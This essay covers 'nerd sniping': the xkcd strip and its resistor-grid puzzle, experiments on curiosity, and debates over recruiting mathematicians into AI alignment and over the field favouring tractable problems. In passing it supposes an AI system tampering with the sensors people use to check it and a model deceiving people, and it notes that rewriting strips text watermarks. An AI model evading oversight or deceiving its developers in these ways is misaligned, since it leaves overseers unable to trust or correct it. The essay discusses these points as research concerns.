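# Nerd sniping: absorbing puzzles and the choice of research problems

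## The 2007 comic, its puzzle and the spread of the word

Nerd sniping means distracting a technical person from what they were doing by presenting them with an interesting problem. The term comes from xkcd, Randall Munroe's web comic about science, mathematics and programming. People who work on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, also use the term. Some hope to draw talented people into the field with good puzzles, while others worry that good puzzles have drawn the field away from the problems that matter most.

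Munroe published *Nerd Sniping*, the 356th xkcd strip, on 12 December 2007. A character called Black Hat sits beside a pedestrian crossing, holding a sign face down. "There's a certain type of brain that's easily disabled," he tells a friend. When shown an interesting problem, he says, "it involuntarily drops everything else to work on it." When a physicist reaches the middle of the road, Black Hat calls out and lifts the sign, which shows a grid of resistors and asks for the resistance between two marked points. The physicist stops, starts on a solution, abandons it for another, and a truck drives through the spot where he was standing. The friend refuses to join in. Black Hat urges him to make his own sign and tells him that physicists score two points and mathematicians three.

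Munroe came across the problem in the Google Labs Aptitude Test, according to the strip's hover text, which adds that he and a professor "filled a blackboard without getting anywhere" (reproduced in *Nerd Sniping*, on the fan-written guide Explain xkcd). Google released this mock examination on 30 September 2004 to attract recruits. *Mathematica's Google Aptitude* (Pegg and Weisstein, 2004) works through its 21 questions, including one asking for a haiku about search traffic and, as number 10, the resistor grid. In July of that year Google had put up a billboard beside a Silicon Valley highway asking for the first ten-digit prime in the consecutive digits of the constant e. Anyone who found the answer, 7427466391, and typed it in as a web address reached a second puzzle.

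Munroe spoke at Google on 7 December 2007, five days before the strip appeared. *xkcd Creator Randall Munroe at Google* (Beale, 2007) confirms the date. According to Explain xkcd, he told the audience that question 10 had more or less sniped him, and that he was irritated to discover it was a research problem in modern physics, far harder than the questions around it. Fans on the site guess that the question may test whether a candidate can recognise a lost cause and move on, since somebody who can't will never reach the easier questions after it. Google may not have planned this, but a person who is sniped does miss other problems they could have solved.

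The mathematician John Conway told a story about himself that is much like the strip. ColinTheMathmo, in *Coxeter Once Nerd Sniped Conway*, gives it twice, once as Conway told it in 2015 and once from a published interview. The geometer Donald Coxeter lectured at Cambridge on a theorem that he could prove only case by case, and asked for a single proof. Conway left the room thinking about it. He was crossing a road when the idea came to him, and he stopped and was hit by a truck (a garbage truck in the 2015 telling). Bruised, he limped back and told Coxeter the solution, which became a joint paper. He afterwards called the theorem "the murder weapon". Conway didn't know the term nerd sniping and was delighted when ColinTheMathmo explained it to him. Explain xkcd suggests that the story may have inspired the strip, but its only evidence is the resemblance. Conway stopped because he had seen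 the answer, whereas the physicist in the strip stops because he has seen a problem.

### The resistor puzzle

In the infinite grid on the sign, a one-ohm resistor connects each junction, or node, to each of its four neighbours. The two marked nodes are a knight's move apart, two steps one way and one step the other. The problem is to find how many volts it takes to push one amp in at the first node and out at the second. The school rules for resistors in series and in parallel don't help, because no two resistors in the grid are in series or in parallel.

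The resistance between two adjacent nodes is easier to find, and MathPages' *Infinite Grid of Resistors* gives the usual argument. If four amps enter the grid at one node and drain away far off, then by symmetry one amp flows out through each of the node's four resistors. If four amps instead leave the grid at the neighbouring node, one amp arrives through each of its resistors, by the same symmetry. Solutions for circuits like this one add, so when both happen together, the one-ohm resistor joining the nodes carries two amps and the voltage across it is two volts. Dividing two volts by the four amps passing through the grid gives a resistance of 1/2 ohm.

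This takes a minute or two, but the same trick fails on the marked nodes, where anyone who has followed it will want to try it. Symmetry determines the currents in the four resistors touching a node, but not how the current divides after that.

The way round starts with diagonal neighbours. Write R(m,n) for the resistance between a node and the one m steps across and n steps up. Cserti, in *Application of the lattice Green's function*, treated the voltages on the grid as a sum of waves, which turns the endless set of circuit equations into an integral. For the diagonal it is

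R(1,1) = (1/π) ∫₀^π (1 − cos y)² / √((2 − cos y)² − 1) dy = 2/π, or about 0.637 ohms.

(Substituting u = 1 − cos y reduces the integral to ∫₀² u/√(4 − u²) du, which is 2.)

What remains is arithmetic. At a node where no current enters or leaves the grid, the voltage is the average of the voltages at its four neighbours. Resistances measured from a fixed starting node obey the same averaging rule everywhere except at the starting node. The diagonal neighbour has four neighbours of its own, two of them one step from the start and two of them a knight's move from it. So

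4R(1,1) = 2R(1,0) + 2R(1,2)

8/π = 1 + 2R(1,2)

R(1,2) = 4/π − 1/2, or about 0.773 ohms.

Pegg and Weisstein reached the same value, written as (8 − π)/(2π), with an integral in the program Mathematica.

A careful solver can then start worrying about the infinite grid itself, because the easy argument, as MathPages points out, leaves out where the four amps go. The number of resistors leading outward from one square ring of nodes to the next runs 4, 12, 20, 28 and so on. The resistance out to infinity is therefore roughly 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/20 + 1/28 + ..., which grows without limit, so no finite voltage would drive the current. Strictly, the puzzle has no single answer without an added assumption, normally that the infinite grid behaves as larger and larger finite grids do.

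The problem is absorbing partly because it takes only one sentence and a picture to state. The first step is easy and the second looks similar, so solvers have already put in some effort by the time they find that it needs different mathematics. It is also easy to reach a wrong answer. One reader of Munroe's blog at xkcd (2007) offered a proof that the resistance is zero, reasoning that adding resistors can only lower it. That premise is true, but all the current has to leave the first marked node through four one-ohm resistors and enter the second through four more, and those alone account for 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 ohm. Another reader complained that the problem had appeared on the day of a quantum mechanics final.

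### Whether the reaction is involuntary

Black Hat's "involuntarily" is an empirical claim, and psychologists have tested something close to it. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would accept a physical risk to learn something useless. Participants watched short videos of magic tricks and rated how curious they were about each secret from 1 to 7. A wheel of fortune then showed their chance of losing, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and they could gamble or refuse. If they gambled and won, they might see the trick explained after the session, but if they lost, they could expect an electric shock, set beforehand at a level they found uncomfortable but not painful. On other trials the prize was food, and all participants had gone without eating for at least two hours.

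In the first experiment, 32 participants gambled more often when they were more curious and less often when a shock was likelier. On the magic trials, each one-unit increase in curiosity, as scaled in the statistical model, multiplied the odds of gambling by about 3.2. A second experiment with 29 people repeated the result and found no sign that curiosity had made people more optimistic about the wheel, since curious participants estimated the odds no differently. The pattern also held among 61 people in a brain scanner, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Nobody received a shock, which would matter if participants had guessed this, but 89 percent of those asked rated their expectation of one at three or more out of five.

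So the pull is real, even when the knowledge is trivial. But people refused some gambles, and refused more as the risk rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the pull disables the brain. Two of the 64 people recruited accepted every gamble in the scanner experiments, which makes them the closest match to Black Hat's physicist. The researchers left both out of the analysis because people who never refuse can't show what makes others refuse.

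In one of the four experiments in Hsee and Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* (2016), 54 students came to a laboratory and found electric-shock pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study (described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*). Students clicked more pens when they knew only that some gave shocks and others didn't than when they knew which were which. The effect also appeared with the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard and with pictures of insects.

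Other evidence makes it harder to isolate curiosity as the cause. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), researchers left people alone to think with a shock device within reach. Many shocked themselves and said afterwards that they had been curious. Yet when given a choice of shocks, they showed no clear preference for the unpredictable kind, which curious people should prefer. Most tried every kind, which could be exploration or boredom.

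The best case for something like compulsion rests on the difference between judging that an answer would be worth having and feeling an urge to have it now. FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama (2020), in *The seductive lure of curiosity*, borrow this distinction from research on food and drugs. The urge, called "wanting", doesn't depend on expecting to enjoy the answer. In one set of studies they describe, participants spent effort, time and money to find out how much more they could have won in a game, and felt worse for knowing. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, have since used brain scans to study this kind of regretful curiosity. FitzGibbon and colleagues also note that food ends hunger, whereas an answer can expose a new gap in what a person knows and so keep the search going, as when someone who has got to 1/2 ohm starts wondering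 about the diagonal. The studies they reviewed gave conflicting results on whether people are most curious when they feel close to an answer.

The experiments with magic tricks and shock pens showed people a risk and asked them to decide whether to take it. The results can fairly be read as evidence of a strong urge that people can weigh against that risk. The experiments didn't measure the lapse of attention that the comic depicts and that nearly killed Conway, in which a person loses track of the road and doesn't notice the risk at all.

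### How the word spread

The puzzle soon absorbed the strip's readers, as it does the physicist in the strip. On 17 March 2008 Dan MacIsaac, a physics professor at Buffalo State College, sent the strip to a mailing list for physics teachers and asked for elegant solutions, saying he had none. Marsh (2008), in *resistors & nerd sniping*, replied only with a different xkcd strip, but others addressed the puzzle. In the thread *resistors* (2008), John Denker offered the hint "Fourier transform", and David Bowman pointed out that the list's archive already held a solution he had written in 1999. On Explain xkcd, the comments begin with an argument about whether the puzzle is solvable, and one later visitor remarks that the commenters have been sniped by a demonstration of sniping.

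Munroe applied the word to himself in strip 730, *Circuit Diagram*, a huge nonsensical wiring plan that includes a tangle of one-ohm resistors. In the caption he reports catching himself working out the tangle's resistance and realising that he "had self-nerd-sniped". *Resistor Lattice*, a web page about the original grid, describes a case that was hardly involuntary, in which its writer "wilfully" chose to be sniped, got bogged down in 2016 and came back for more in 2019.

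The puzzle also reached LessWrong, a discussion site that carries much writing on AI alignment. An undated post there, *The Problem in the “Nerd Sniping” xkcd Comic*, derives the resistance by imagining a random walk on the grid and calculating how many more times the walker should expect to visit the starting node than the other marked node. The post ends by telling readers they are now "immune to being paralysed in front of a truck".

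The word has acquired several senses, which call for different evidence. As a prank, it is something one person does to another, and it works if the victim stops. As a confession, it describes something that has happened to the speaker, often with a touch of pride. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has used it of himself this way. As a recruiting method, it means offering a good problem in the hope that the solver will stay, which Google tried to do before the word existed. The test is who comes and what they do next. As a criticism, it means that a researcher or a whole field has mistaken an interesting problem for a useful one. To support this charge, a critic has to show that some other use of the time would have achieved more. Recently, people have also applied the word to AI models.

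### Interest, importance and tractability

The criticism depends on distinguishing a research problem's importance, which is how much would be gained by solving it, from its tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of work is likely to bring. The resistor grid is tractable for anyone who knows Fourier methods, but solving it gains almost nothing, though Cserti argues that the method is a good introduction to ideas from solid-state physics. In AI alignment, a problem can be important but hard to make progress on. A reliable way to check what a very capable AI system is really trying to do would be very valuable, but a year's work on it might produce nothing. Neither importance nor tractability is enough by itself to justify spending a year on a problem.

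There is no obvious connection between how absorbing a problem is and how important it is. There is only some connection with tractability, because people tend to get hooked on problems where they can see a first step, and those problems can sometimes be solved. But the first step may be the only easy one, as Munroe and the professor found at the blackboard.

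## Recruiting alignment researchers with interesting problems

If strong mathematicians choose problems for how absorbing they are, a field that wants their help needs absorbing problems to show them. A commenter on LessWrong argued this in *Why are the people who could be doing safety research, but aren’t*, a thread about what might be keeping the 50 people who would help alignment research most out of the field. Alignment had no established place in universities, but the commenter doubted that career risk fully explained their absence, because the best mathematicians weren't seeking the exciting and fairly safe jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind either. The commenter guessed that they "primarily pick topics that they find interesting, not important". Someone like that can agree that alignment matters enormously and still choose to work on number theory. The commenter therefore advised people who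 think alignment needs new basic theory to stop promoting the open problems as important and work on making them interesting.

Another participant objected that many scientists in the Second World War had chosen their work by what was at stake. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did important work only grudgingly, but Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and John von Neumann seemed to set their priorities by what mattered. The first commenter wondered whether they had done so only once the bomb was an engineering project with government backing, and pointed out that nobody raced to unify quantum mechanics and gravity during the war. The objector replied that Fermi, Szilard and others had got the government involved in the first place. But they did it through politics, engineering and physics whose foundations were already established. The example is good evidence that high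 stakes can motivate first-rate scientists who roughly know what to do, but much weaker evidence that high stakes will get anyone to invent a new branch of mathematics.

The thread also included more mundane explanations. Many talented people may never have come across the problem, or may have heard of it only from an adviser who called it pseudoscience. Most people choose careers by habit and by copying those around them. Some researchers close to tenure may be avoiding other fields for fear of nerd sniping. To the extent that these explanations are right, it matters less whether recruiters say "interesting" or "important", because the people they want haven't heard either case presented fairly.

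In 2022 a mathematics graduate student asked the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. The question was an informal test of whether interesting problems could attract researchers. The student believed that safety research would be valuable, but couldn't work on mathematics that wasn't beautiful, and had read about five papers without liking any. Readers sent dozens of suggestions. The student gave "a lot of solid 'maybe's" to a list that included logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The student thought that writing on corrigibility, which means getting an AI system to accept correction from its developers, was useful but treated the mathematics almost as an afterthought. An argument about simulated worlds seemed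 cooler to the student but less practical.

The student wanted problems that can be solved without reference to the real world, such as whether an algorithm of a certain speed exists for a certain task. AI safety mostly offered the earlier job of turning a worry about the real world into a mathematical problem. One person who answered agreed that nobody yet knew how to state most of the field's open problems precisely enough to settle them with mathematics. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who hopes to recruit by nerd sniping, which needs problems that can be stated clearly and briefly, like the resistor problem that fits on a sign.

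### Scott Aaronson's move to OpenAI

The best-known attempt to recruit someone this way, if that is what it was, involved Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing. He had known about the AI-risk community since about 2005 but kept his distance because he couldn't see what anyone could usefully do. Aaronson wrote in *OpenAI!* in June 2022 that readers of his blog had asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He wanted a technical question, even a small one, that he could potentially answer and on which he had an unusual angle. He said he had a terrible record with topics he merely felt he should work on, and described his career as "letting myself get nerd-sniped by one puzzle after the next". Money mattered less, though he guessed that $500,000 might justify a year's leave to his family, provided some team had interesting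 problems for him.

Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether Aaronson was serious. After long conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided he was, and took a year's leave to work on the theory of AI safety. He still didn't have his question, but he listed three possible projects: how to learn in an environment where one wrong query might kill you, what counts as an explanation of a neural network's output, and how a weaker agent can check the work of a stronger one. All three suited a specialist in computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. When a reader suggested he might be too old to learn AI, he replied that his work would be "continuous with what I've done for the rest of my career".

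Aaronson explained his reasons for working on alignment more fully in 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that scientists can't work on even the most important problem in the world without a research programme. They need either a clear mathematical theory or data, so that they can check their ideas against something outside their own heads. He said alignment had lacked both for decades, but language models such as GPT-3 had now supplied data, along with misuse that people could study, from homework cheating to propaganda. This argument is about tractability, and it would apply even to researchers who don't enjoy puzzles. But when Filan suggested that Aaronson found the work interesting enough to spend a year on whether or not it had much to do with AI causing doom, Aaronson agreed.

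Filan also asked how preventing cheating could lead to preventing a catastrophe. Aaronson compared it with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers had solved many smaller problems that, as far as he could tell, anyone would have to solve to reach the answer, but they didn't know how much work was left.

### The watermark

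The project that came closest to practical use was a method of marking AI-written text so that software could later recognise it. This project wasn't on Aaronson's original list.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's design replaces the random draw. A cryptographic function takes a secret key and the last few tokens, and gives each candidate token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, which looks random to anyone without the key. If the model assigned that candidate probability pᵢ, the software chooses the token with the largest value of

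rᵢ^(1/pᵢ).

The exponent preserves the model's own probabilities. Choosing the largest value is the same as choosing the smallest value of (−ln rᵢ)/pᵢ. If rᵢ is random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at an average rate of pᵢ. Among several such events, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The probabilities add up to 1, so token i is chosen with probability pᵢ, exactly as in the ordinary draw. A reader without the key should therefore notice no loss of quality.

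Someone who has the key can recalculate the numbers for a finished text. The numbers for the tokens in the text average about 1/2 if it came from another source, and more if it is watermarked. For example, if two tokens are equally likely at every step, the rule picks the one with the higher number, and the higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3. Over 200 steps, chance typically shifts the average by about 0.02, so the difference between 1/2 and 2/3 is about eight times what chance would usually produce. The method fails when each token is nearly certain, as when the model recites a famous poem, because the numbers then have almost no effect on which token is picked. Thorough rewriting also removes the watermark, since it changes the tokens used to calculate the numbers.

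In 2025, Aaronson told a reader in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that OpenAI had never deployed the watermark, partly because it feared losing customers. A student who wants to cheat can switch to a product without a watermark, so a company that adds one alone may lose business and prevent little cheating. Google DeepMind did deploy something very similar, called SynthID, although people then had to apply for access to the detector.

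Aaronson had planned to return full-time to quantum computing after his year at OpenAI. Instead, he announced in the same 2025 post a grant to build an alignment group in Austin. Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, lists the grant as $1,650,000 over three years, recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy. The group was to study interpretability (what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does), hidden backdoors in models, and how models behave on data unlike their training data. Aaronson also wanted it to act as a "consulting shop" to which alignment researchers could bring problems in theoretical computer science, so that the theorists would still have puzzles to work on, but ones chosen by people who needed the answers.

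### What his case is evidence for

The recruitment succeeded, since Aaronson came and stayed. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who has recruited people for AI safety in France, doubts that it did much for safety. He thinks Aaronson's work at OpenAI applied techniques he already knew from his old field and was streetlighting, or working where progress is easy to see. Aaronson's remark about continuity supports the claim about techniques. But people recruit outsiders largely for their techniques, so the criticism has to rest on the choice of problem. Segerie has a point about that choice, because a watermark does nothing to control the goals of a very capable AI system. It does help to catch people who misuse a model, and Google's use of a similar one suggests that the idea had practical value.

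About two years before he made this criticism, Segerie had also tried recruiting for raw ability. He organised the Von Neumann Symposium, an event on the problem of corrigibility, and sought out International Mathematical Olympiad medallists and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris, one of the most selective institutions in France. By his account, it didn't work. The people who succeeded in the field over the long term already cared about it, had often read the rationalist essays on LessWrong, and were willing to share their work online. ML4Good, a series of training camps, therefore scores applicants on several indicators besides intelligence.

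Segerie anticipated the objection that his recruits were too young. Someone who knew the French groups replied that they hadn't found doctoral students to work on alignment, but hadn't tried to.

None of this is strong evidence. Aaronson is one unusual person, and he had said publicly how he could be recruited. Segerie didn't report how many people he approached, or how many would have stayed if he had stressed the danger instead of the puzzle. People who arrive already motivated have usually read more and know more people in the field, and this could explain their success instead of their motivation. A proper test would be to make the two pitches to similar people, follow both groups for several years, and have judges rate their work without knowing which pitch each person had heard.

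The Aaronson case doesn't clearly favour puzzles over an ordinary job offer. Colbourn (2023), in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*, argued that recruiting Aaronson seemed to have taken only a serious approach from OpenAI. That fits the facts fairly well, since Aaronson accepted before he had settled on a question. Colbourn proposed a prestigious fellowship that would pay people such as the mathematician Terence Tao perhaps $5 million for a year on alignment. But one of his own examples weakens his case. The technology company Huawei recruited four winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and all of them kept working in areas close to their earlier research. He also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, that people who excel where feedback is quick and clear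 may do poorly where it isn't, and that funders wouldn't be able to tell. The proposal remains untested because Colbourn couldn't find an organisation to run it.

Aaronson defended his approach again in the comments on his 2025 announcement. A reader, Mostafa Touny, asked why proofs would help AI safety more than the work of engineers, and warned that following "mere curiosity" isn't always healthy. Aaronson answered that theoretical computer science had created the foundations of modern cryptography, so it was at least worth investigating whether it could help with alignment. He added that he had never been much of a software engineer, so his alternatives were probably moral philosophy and political advocacy. He found the warning about curiosity very hard to reconcile with the ethos that leads to good science.

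This is a reasonable defence of how Aaronson spends his own time, but a weaker one of the grant, because a funder can choose among people with different skills. He had given another reader a better reason, which he credited to Ilya Sutskever and others at OpenAI: when the concern is safety, it isn't enough that a method worked when somebody tried it, and knowing what can be proved becomes much more valuable.

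### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began recruiting across disciplines on a much larger scale. Its Alignment Project sought researchers "who may have never considered this topic before" (*The Alignment Project Application Guidance*). The institute's *Our priority research areas* presents problems as "discipline-specific questions" and suggests that readers go directly to their own specialities, so an economist can begin with a problem in economics and learn about alignment from there. The institute warns that some subjects have more detailed problems only because its staff and collaborators have worked on them more, and that the detail does not indicate importance. Researchers who like a well-posed question may be drawn to those subjects anyway.

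The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reported in February 2026 that more than 800 applications had come from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, with up to £27 million available in total. The criteria included relevance and feasibility, and the institute's team helped shortlisted applicants better explain how their research would help. Aaronson's story includes no such safeguard against attractive but useless problems.

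Many of the winners, like Aaronson, are applying the tools of their own fields, though it is too early to judge the results. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to study, among other things, what happens when designers decide what an AI system remembers and forgets. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce.

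Hundreds of research teams applied for the UK AI Security Institute's first round of alignment grants. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the number of applications can't show how much the problems themselves attracted researchers. The institute had expected to open a second round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme that year as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

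### Mathematicians looking for new work in 2026

Advances in AI have given mathematicians a reason to reconsider their careers, largely independent of any recruiting pitch. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, acknowledging that AI can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. Two months earlier, a discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians, recorded for Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, had centred on what mathematicians value about doing mathematics.

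The LessWrong post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026) describes the change from inside a university. A year earlier, the writer's colleagues responded to arguments about AI risk with incredulous stares. They still stare, but then they ask what they should do. Senior mathematicians are leaving for AI companies, some without having thought about extinction risk for five minutes. The writer aims first to reach them before they leave, and regards recruiting them to alignment as a stretch goal.

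The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced after the ceremony that he was joining OpenAI. Cohen (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* that Tsimerman is switching to safety research because he is so worried about AI, and that he had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone. He seems more like Szilard than Aaronson, since the stakes seem to have moved him. But he too plans to use the methods of his old field, specifically formal language and verification.

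Under the same LessWrong post, a commenter asked whether turning alignment problems into neat mathematics to nerd-snipe people had ever accomplished anything. The commenter remembered that in about 2012 to 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment organisation, tried to isolate parts of the problem that mathematicians would enjoy, before it mostly gave up on completing its technical agenda in time. Another commenter thought many of the problems were ill-defined or too hard. One example is how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Nothing in mathematics corresponds to that situation, so a researcher needs philosophy to decide what a good answer would look like before there is anything to prove.

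Lionel Levine, a mathematician, used the thread to announce a new attempt to draw mathematicians into AI safety, a public collection of problems. While he worked on a survey paper, the AI models Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it, in eight research agendas. A mathematician who takes one on can now ask a model to try it first. Models are most likely to solve the clean, self-contained problems that the graduate student wanted in 2022. Deciding which vague worries to turn into precise questions is harder to delegate, because a proof checker can't check whether a correct theorem is relevant to the original worry.

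## The criticism that alignment research follows solvable puzzles

Critics within alignment have repeatedly accused their colleagues of misjudging which problems are relevant to the original worry, but they disagree about who is at fault. In 2021 the alignment researcher Adam Shimi blamed the appeal of MIRI's mathematics. In 2023 Segerie made a similar complaint about interpretability, which is mostly experimental. In December 2024 John Wentworth, who has a high opinion of theorists and physicists, said that most of the field was avoiding the hard problems.

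Shimi was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had described most alignment work as seeming "mostly fake or pointless or predictable". MIRI's older work is in agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of ideal reasoning and decision-making. Shimi said that this work tended to nerd-snipe a particular group of newcomers because it was the only formal part of the field, and that it gained this formality by giving up most of what matters about alignment. He also described three people he had mentored, who cared about the problem and could think well about it but believed they needed far more mathematics before they could contribute. These are his only concrete cases, and the three seem to have been deferring to a famous organisation about what counted as real work, rather than being nerd-sniped.

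Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Shimi had misdescribed the organisation's views. He pointed out that, of the researchers whose work Shimi had listed as promising, MIRI funded one, employed another, and had publicised Wentworth's work at Yudkowsky's request. MIRI and Shimi therefore seemed to agree fairly well about which work was better than the rest. Yudkowsky's claim, as Bensinger understood it, was that all this work combined, including MIRI's, fell far short of what was needed to prevent human extinction. Shimi admitted that he had written in frustration and stated impressions as facts. Bensinger conceded that Shimi's impression was understandable, because MIRI had once put almost all its research effort into this kind of theory. The exchange corrected Shimi's account of MIRI's views but does little to explain why newcomers chose the mathematics.

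In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) reported that 14 of the 16 research projects that June at ARENA, an advanced training programme in AI safety, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. At the last three ML4Good camps, all the students had started out interested in interpretability. Segerie included himself in the criticism. He had wondered how to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and had gone into interpretability "without asking too many questions".

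These counts show that interpretability was popular, but not that too many people worked on it. Segerie argued that they did, because researchers could probably reach most of the practical goals of interpretability more easily by other means. For example, he expected that a company whose model was deceiving people would discover this by prompting the model and watching what it did, rather than by tracing its internal computations. He wanted more people to work on the technical side of regulation, on tests for dangerous capabilities and on explaining the risks to the public.

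Richard Ngo, who has also written widely on alignment, strongly disagreed. He pointed out that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and thought that understanding neural networks might prove useful just as unpredictably. He argued that alignment researchers reason too much backwards from the outcome they want and too little forwards from questions that give useful feedback. But he accepted that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight, based on Segerie's numbers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team later changed direction, also thought it hard to predict what the research would make possible. But he favoured trying it on practical tasks, because a researcher who doesn't really understand the model will fail at them.

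In a later review of his own post, Segerie withdrew part of the criticism. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many components that people can try to interpret separately, had worked better than he expected. He said he had been too confident, and had probably been wrong to think that useful results would be too dangerous to publish. But he still couldn't name a technique for tracing a model's internal mechanisms that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He still thought too many junior researchers worked on interpretability, and was pleased that several training programmes had since broadened their teaching. He said he schedules interpretability early in his seminar "to nerd-snipe students' attention", since it engages them more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions.

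### How easy problems win researchers and funding

Wentworth extended the charge to most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He begins with the joke that gave streetlighting its name, about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth wants more work on bottleneck problems, which somebody must solve before the larger goal is within reach.

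Wentworth explains streetlighting mainly as a selection effect, which can happen even if no one is foolish. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob, with similar training and a few months' support. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. She learns why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months he has some small results. They may not help with the larger goal, but Bob feels that he is making progress and his funders can see it, so he stays and they keep funding him. As this repeats, most of the people left in the field are working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could be the right ones,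 since the same selection would happen in either case.

He thinks AI companies choose their safety strategies by a similar process. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build very capable AI hears different views from two respected thinkers and adopts the one that is easier to reconcile with racing.

Wentworth's other explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol starts on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees nowhere to start, and turns back to something easier. She justifies this afterwards, and may say that the easier problem is a useful step or that future AI systems will deal with the harder one.

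Flinching is almost the reverse of nerd sniping. The physicist in the comic can't leave a puzzle alone, but Carol is unable to keep working on hers, and the problem she retreats to doesn't have to interest her much. Bob would keep his funding whether debate fascinated or bored him.

The critics tend not to distinguish between fascination, quick feedback, and career or funding incentives. Only fascination is nerd sniping in the strict sense. One way to tell them apart is by what would make a researcher stop. Someone who is fascinated may carry on without pay or results, like the writer who returned to the resistor grid after three years. Someone motivated by quick feedback will get discouraged when the results stop coming, and someone following incentives will switch to other problems when the jobs and grants are there instead.

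The remedies differ too. A fascinated researcher can agree with a colleague beforehand on what a result would have to change and when to stop. This wouldn't help Alice, who stopped readily. She needed a way to measure progress before the whole problem was solved, or colleagues who could tell an informative failure from a few wasted months. If funders reward whatever is easiest to count, telling someone on a short grant to be less curious won't help. The funders have to change, for instance by paying for a careful account of why an approach fails.

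Segerie's hackathon figures seem best explained by fascination, since a short event probably does little for anyone's career. The fierce competition he reported for interpretability places at MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, could reflect fascination or the hope of a job. Hiring may explain more of MIRI's mathematical work than Shimi supposed. One of Wentworth's critics said their understanding was that around 2012 MIRI's leaders thought several problems needed solving, and concentrated on decision theory because they could best hire researchers for it.

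Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can see how to approach problems that leave others stuck. He would also keep them mostly separate from the existing field, which he thinks has recruited too many fairly typical science undergraduates through student clubs. This makes sense if the trouble is that researchers flinch from hard problems. It does less about selection by funders, because a physicist with nothing to show after a year is in the same position as Alice. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* also said that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS participants, having earlier described the typical participant as someone with a physics doctorate or an experienced technical professional. If people like that are streetlighting too, recruiting for more technical skill won't solve the problem.

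A larger gap in the argument is that Wentworth mostly assumes the field is streetlighting and refers readers elsewhere for the case. His account of how easy problems could take over a field is convincing, but it doesn't show that they have taken over this one.

### The case for tractable problems

Wentworth's critic replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a justified focus on tractability. Many of the supposed core problems are statements of ignorance, such as that nobody knows what is going on inside a large neural network. A researcher can't work on that as a mathematician could work on Fermat's last theorem until somebody turns it into a problem with a recognisable solution, such as how to edit a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Two of the things Carol does, adding a simplifying assumption and trying an easier version, are standard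 ways of attacking any hard problem. The critic defends them on the condition that somebody eventually solves the hard version.

The resistor puzzle illustrates both the good and the bad kind of easier problem. For a solver who is stuck on the marked nodes, working out the resistance between diagonal neighbours is useful, because a few lines of arithmetic then give the original answer. Finding the resistance between adjacent nodes in a triangular grid is even easier, but it doesn't help solve the puzzle. Both would look like progress to a funder who didn't know the subject.

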